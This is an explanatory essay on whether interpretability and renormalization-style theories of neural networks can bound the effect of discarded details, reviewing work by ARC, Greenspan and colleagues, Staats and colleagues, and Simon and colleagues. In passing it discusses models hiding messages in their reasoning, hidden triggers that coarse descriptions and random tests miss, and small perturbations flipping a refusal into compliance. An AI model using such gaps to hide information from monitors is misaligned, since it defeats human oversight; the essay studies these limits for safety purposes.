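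The 2026 paper includes only one small training experiment, in which Wu and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using gradients of the estimated error with $K=2$. Training on samples worked slightly better for the same number of operations. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the network moves away from its random initialization. The estimates are also biased, and these errors may build up over many training steps, while random sampling errors tend to cancel.

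The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, so that it always identifies the high-order terms to track. ARC has ideas for the inductive step but no algorithm, and expects it to be much harder than the base case. ARC's long-term plan, set out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low.

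### A pass mark without readable features

The specification by Greenspan and colleagues requires an error budget but does not define how well a coarse-graining scheme must perform to succeed. ARC's standard does, and anyone can check whether a scheme meets it by comparing the scheme's error with that of sampling at equal compute. The standard has also been useful in research. ARC says it discovered the details that made cumulant propagation accurate only after setting itself the goal of beating sampling. However, the standard so far concerns the average error over many random networks, which is weaker than a worst-case bound for a particular network.

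However, people may learn nothing they can use from a successful estimate. ARC expects that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. The person who removed gender-related features from the profession classifier needed to know what the features meant, and could not have learned that from an accurate estimate of the classifier's average error. Both programmes also leave the user to choose what to measure. ARC's method needs a formal definition of the dangerous event and, for now, an input distribution in closed form, which real text does not have.

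For trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part selected by training plus a random part. This resembles Vaintrob's picture of a few circuits on a noisy background, except that ARC's structured part need not be readable. The two approaches could be combined, since a list of features would count as part of an explanation in ARC's sense if it made the estimate more accurate. This would give the renormalization agenda a numerical test of its features, but nobody appears to have tried it.

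## Can the influence of discarded details be bounded?

A coarse description of a network is of little use for safety if dangerous behaviour can hide in the details it leaves out. Greenspan and colleagues therefore want each description to come with a limit on how much the discarded details can change a chosen observable, a property they call separation of scales. They hope it would address several problems, including models that hide messages in apparently random words of their written reasoning, and analyses that treat a remainder as Gaussian noise and then fail on new kinds of input.

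### A strict bound and a probable one

Let $c$ stand for the coarse variables that a description keeps, $s$ for the discarded ones, and $X(c,s)$ for the observable. The strict form of the guarantee is

$$|X(c,s+\delta)-X(c,s)|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all allowed } c,\ s \text{ and } \delta .$$

For every coarse state, no allowed change $\delta$ in the discarded directions moves $X$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The allowed changes must be limited in size, since a large enough change in almost any direction will affect something. If $X$ is a weighted sum $w\cdot s$ and $\delta$ has length at most $r$, the largest possible change in $X$ is $r|w|$.

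For a deep network, multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a perturbation gives a valid bound. With 24 layers and a factor of 1.5 per layer, the product is about 17,000. To keep $X$ within 0.1, the bound would require perturbations smaller than 0.000006. Real perturbations usually grow far less, so the bound is too loose to be useful. A better bound has to use what the particular network has learned.

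Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version is more achievable:

$$P\big(\,|X-\langle X\rangle_c|>\varepsilon\ \big|\ c\,\big)\le p ,$$

where $\langle X\rangle_c$ is the average of $X$ for a given coarse state. They would prefer the strict version, and for safety the difference is large. With $p$ at one in a million, a model that answers a billion requests could exceed the tolerance a thousand times. A person who searches for harmful inputs isn't drawing them at random either, so $p$ does not limit that person's success rate. Greenspan and colleagues also hope to show that adversarial fluctuations in the discarded part cannot move an observable beyond a known tolerance, and only the strict version would establish that.

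The value of $p$ also depends heavily on what one assumes about the distribution of $X$. Suppose that, for a given coarse state, $X$ has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution, gives $p=0.01$. If $X$ is Gaussian, $p$ is about $10^{-23}$. A measured average error supports only the first figure, because it doesn't show that $X$ is Gaussian.

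### Screening and locality

Coarse variables screen off fine ones if

$$P(X\mid c,s)=P(X\mid c),$$

which means that someone who knows $c$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $s$. Greenspan and colleagues want this to hold, at least approximately, at every step from one scale to the next, and call it hierarchical conditional independence. They see it as close to causal abstraction, in which a simplified model has to give the right answers about interventions as well as observations, but with a scale and error bounds added.

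Screening alone does not give the strict bound, because it concerns only states that occur. For example, if $X=c+100s$ and $s$ is zero on all ordinary inputs, the coarse variable $c$ screens off $s$ perfectly, but an input that raises $s$ to 0.01 changes $X$ by 1.

In many physical systems locality closes this gap. The chain of magnets from the earlier coarse-graining example shows how. Each magnet interacts only with its two neighbours, so anything that happens beyond the magnet at distance $r$ can reach the magnet at the origin only through the ones in between. For a chain with coupling $K$ and no external field near the origin, the average direction of the magnet there, on a scale from −1 to 1, can change by at most

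$$\varepsilon = 2\tanh^r K .$$

This is a strict bound on that average for any change to the distant part of the chain, even an adversarial one, as long as the nearby couplings stay the same.

| Coupling $K$ | $\varepsilon$ at distance 10 | $\varepsilon$ at distance 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0009 | $3\times10^{-17}$ |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.000002 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.32 |

Locality helps much less when the coupling is strong, because influence then travels far. The same happens in other systems near a critical point, where parts affect each other over very long distances. Greenspan and colleagues suggest looking for similar regimes in networks because small changes in those regimes could have amplified effects on behaviour.

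One extra connection can also make the bound too weak to be useful. If a direct link of strength 0.5 joins the origin to the magnet at distance 10, the bound for $K=0.5$ rises from 0.0009 to 0.92.

### Small directions with large effects

A direction's variance is a poor guide to its effect on an observable, as the earlier refusal score example showed. For instance, a direction with variance 0.0001 and a weight of 100 in the observable contributes $0.0001\times100^2=1$ to the observable's variance.

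In a ReLU network, rescaling the weights and biases can change a neuron's variance by any positive factor without changing the function the network computes. For example, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 reduces its variance by a factor of 10,000. A cutoff on variance alone therefore cannot bound the effect of the details it discards.

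Weighting each direction by its average effect fixes this problem but not the problem of rare triggers. If a trigger occurs on one in 10,000 inputs, testers who try 10,000 random inputs have a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it.

Greenspan and colleagues also warn of dangerously irrelevant features, the counterpart of the dangerously irrelevant couplings described earlier. Such a feature can be correctly measured as shrinking while the observable still depends on whether it is present at all. A misjudged readout weight is a simpler fault, because a better measure of relevance would correct it.

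Discarded details that barely change a model's scores can still change its decision. Suppose a model scores "refuse" at 2.000 and "comply" at 1.999, and chooses the option with the higher score. A discarded detail that adds 0.002 to the second score changes the decision to "comply". If discarded details change each score by at most $\varepsilon$, the decision is guaranteed to stay the same only when the two scores differ by more than $2\varepsilon$.

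The influence of discarded details is harder to bound in generated text because each chosen word becomes part of the next input. If discarded details have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each word, a 1,000-word text has a 63 per cent chance of differing from the original somewhere. A useful observable for text would have to detect dangerous differences without being affected by harmless ones.

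### Small singular values in transformers

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, studied a related case, the small singular values of weight matrices in trained language models. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. One way to compress a network is to set the smallest ones to zero. Removing a singular value changes the layer's output by that value times the activation's component along the corresponding direction, so the size of the change depends on both. A singular value of 0.2 with an activation component of 10 contributes 2, while a singular value of 1 with a component of 0.5 contributes 0.5.

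The singular values of a large random matrix fall within a known range. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, the range is 0.5 to 1.5 in suitable units. In the MLP blocks of BERT and Pythia, two families of language models, training pushed some values above this range and others below it. The directions corresponding to both groups overlapped strongly with principal components of the activations, while most directions for values inside the range did not. This suggests that the networks learned some of their small singular values rather than keeping them from random initialization.

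Staats and colleagues then sorted the singular values of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters into ten equal groups. They removed one group at a time from all matrices of a given type and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth always did serious damage. In the two matrices of the MLP blocks, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a group from the middle, so a cutoff that discards the smallest values first would remove some that matter more than those it keeps.

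Fine-tuning seemed to make the small values more important. When the researchers removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. When they fine-tuned it first and removed the values afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. But in the first case, fine-tuning could have repaired the damage from the removal, so the comparison does not show that the small values were unimportant before fine-tuning. The researchers also infer that pruning an aligned model could remove its alignment, which is a reasonable worry, but they did not test an aligned model.

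Staats and colleagues got a different result with a small image classifier, a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing the smallest 20 per cent of the singular values from its three layers of 512 neurons barely changed its test accuracy of 53 per cent. A version trained in the lazy regime, where weights stay close to their starting values, lost much more accuracy. In another experiment, they removed most of the singular-value mass from the first two layers. A normally trained network still had 50 per cent accuracy, but one whose first two layers had been frozen during training dropped to random guessing.

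This is awkward for the theory because field-theory calculations are easiest in the lazy regime, where this kind of compression worked worst. The encouraging half of the result is based on average accuracy, which would look the same even if the removed directions controlled the answer on a few unusual images.

### From measurements to a guarantee

Greenspan and colleagues present the bound as a goal. They expect it to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and want to work from there towards realistic networks. They note that physicists can prove separation of scales for many high-energy and idealised condensed-matter theories, and in other systems support it with evidence such as scaling laws. For networks, they propose a similar empirical check, in which researchers perturb the directions that are irrelevant under the theory, such as the tail of a spectrum, and see whether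 the observable stays within its tolerance.

Such a check can refute a claimed bound but cannot prove one, because the largest change found is only a lower limit on the true maximum. Suppose a description discards 1,000 directions and the observable responds to just one of them. A random perturbation of length 1 has a component of about 0.03 along that direction. Even the largest component in 10,000 random trials would typically be only about 0.13, producing about an eighth of the change that a perturbation of the same length along that direction would cause.

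Random tests support a probabilistic claim. If none of 10,000 independent trials exceeds the tolerance, the true rate of exceeding it is below 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to perturbations drawn in the same way. Searching with gradients finds stronger perturbations, but failing to find one that exceeds the tolerance does not prove that none exists.

### Where the comparison with physics may fail

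When PIBBSS published its research plan in 2025, a reader doubted that renormalization would suit transformers, because full attention seems designed to mix information from many scales. Each attention head can link any word to any earlier one, which gives about 500,000 possible pairs in a text of 1,000 words. Each link resembles the extra connection in the chain of magnets. PIBBSS agreed that a theory of attention would be non-local in the input, but replied that long-range dependence only changes the kind of renormalization needed. Much also depends on how distance is defined.

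The reply is right that influence might fall off with distance in some learned representation, even if it does not in the text. But the bound for the chain depended on a known rate of decay. Until someone finds a distance in a transformer over which influence decays at a similarly known rate, allowing non-local interactions removes the objection to using renormalization but does not bound the influence of the discarded details.

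PIBBSS itself raised the lack of large gaps between scales as a problem. A chemist can ignore most of the structure of an atomic nucleus because the nucleus is tens of thousands of times smaller than the atom. A kernel whose eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$ has no such gap. With a cutoff after mode 100, the first discarded eigenvalue is 98 per cent as large as the last one kept. Some measured kernels do have gaps, such as the cliffs that Lin found, but a gap alone does not bound how much the discarded modes affect an observable.

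Renormalization can work without a gap. At a critical point, fluctuations occur at all scales, but the influence of irrelevant couplings still falls as a power of the scale. If it falls as the inverse square, coarse-graining by a factor of 10 reduces it a hundredfold. But this requires the discarded couplings to be irrelevant, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues found that almost every interaction in their model of wide networks is relevant.

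The same reader objected that renormalization is little help in working backwards, since many different microscopic laws can lead to the same coarse one. PIBBSS answered that it wants to map how a network's representations change with scale, not to run the process backwards. It added that in physics many coarse-graining schemes lead to the same final theory, but conceded that in some physical systems only one of several schemes gives meaningful predictions.

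The many-to-one relation is the difficulty for safety, because a model with a hidden trigger and a model without one could have the same coarse description. The bound has to rule this out. Another reader suggested examining messages between AI systems through several coarse-grainings at once, in case one reveals information that the others miss. PIBBSS replied with interest but doubted that anyone could list all the possible schemes. Using several schemes makes it harder to hide information, but anything they all discard would still go undetected.

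Networks may also lack fixed points. In *Fifty years of Wilsonian renormalization and counting*, Phillips (2023) gives simple fluids as an example of universality, because they differ microscopically but their transitions to gas share the same universal characteristics. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks should have fixed points that group them in this way. If networks did have such fixed points, small changes in data, starting weights or architecture should leave the important features and their ranking mostly intact, and results for one model might carry over to others.

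A bound for one particular network does not require universality, so this objection is less serious than the one about locality. But without universality, researchers might have to derive a new bound for every model and after every round of fine-tuning.

### Theories of averages

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for a physics-like theory of networks, called learning mechanics. The case rests on five kinds of progress: solvable models, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across different systems. The work reviewed mostly describes coarse statistics of learning and favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

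Hyperparameter transfer is one practical use of such a theory. In the usual setup, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider. With a scaling that preserves feature learning at infinite width, the best rate stays nearly constant, so developers can find it with less compute on a narrow model, without knowing what the network has learned. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory concerns infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well in practice.

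Simon and colleagues' evidence for universality also mostly concerns overall similarity. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models become more alike as the models improve. They add that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity. Two models could closely agree on a measure of overall similarity and still differ on the rare inputs that a safety bound has to cover.

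They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that researchers began studying modern networks only recently, that experiments on them are quick, and that the field has attracted many more researchers. They concede that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small pieces are already useful. They also expect people to need a theory they can understand even if AI systems take over much of the research, because human oversight depends on it. These are good reasons to pursue the work, but they do not show that the theory will become detailed enough to support a guarantee.

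Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They cite recent calls for firmer foundations for interpretability, including one by Greenspan and colleagues. Theory could help by working out when interpretability's usual assumptions hold, for example that features are directions, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network, and that each feature matters on only a few inputs. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem, and expect theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

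They also expect the theory to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this to keep the picture simple. That is sensible for predicting how training will go, but less acceptable for safety, because a deliberately planted trigger is a handcrafted special case.

A theory of averages can still yield strong probabilistic bounds if the discarded contributions are independent. Suppose the error in an observable is the sum of 10,000 independent terms, each between −0.001 and 0.001 and averaging zero. The sum has a standard deviation of at most 0.1, and by a standard inequality, the chance that it exceeds 0.5 in size is below one in 100,000. As with the routes through a network, the estimate fails if the terms all have the same sign. Training might align the signs this way, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together towards the same objective.
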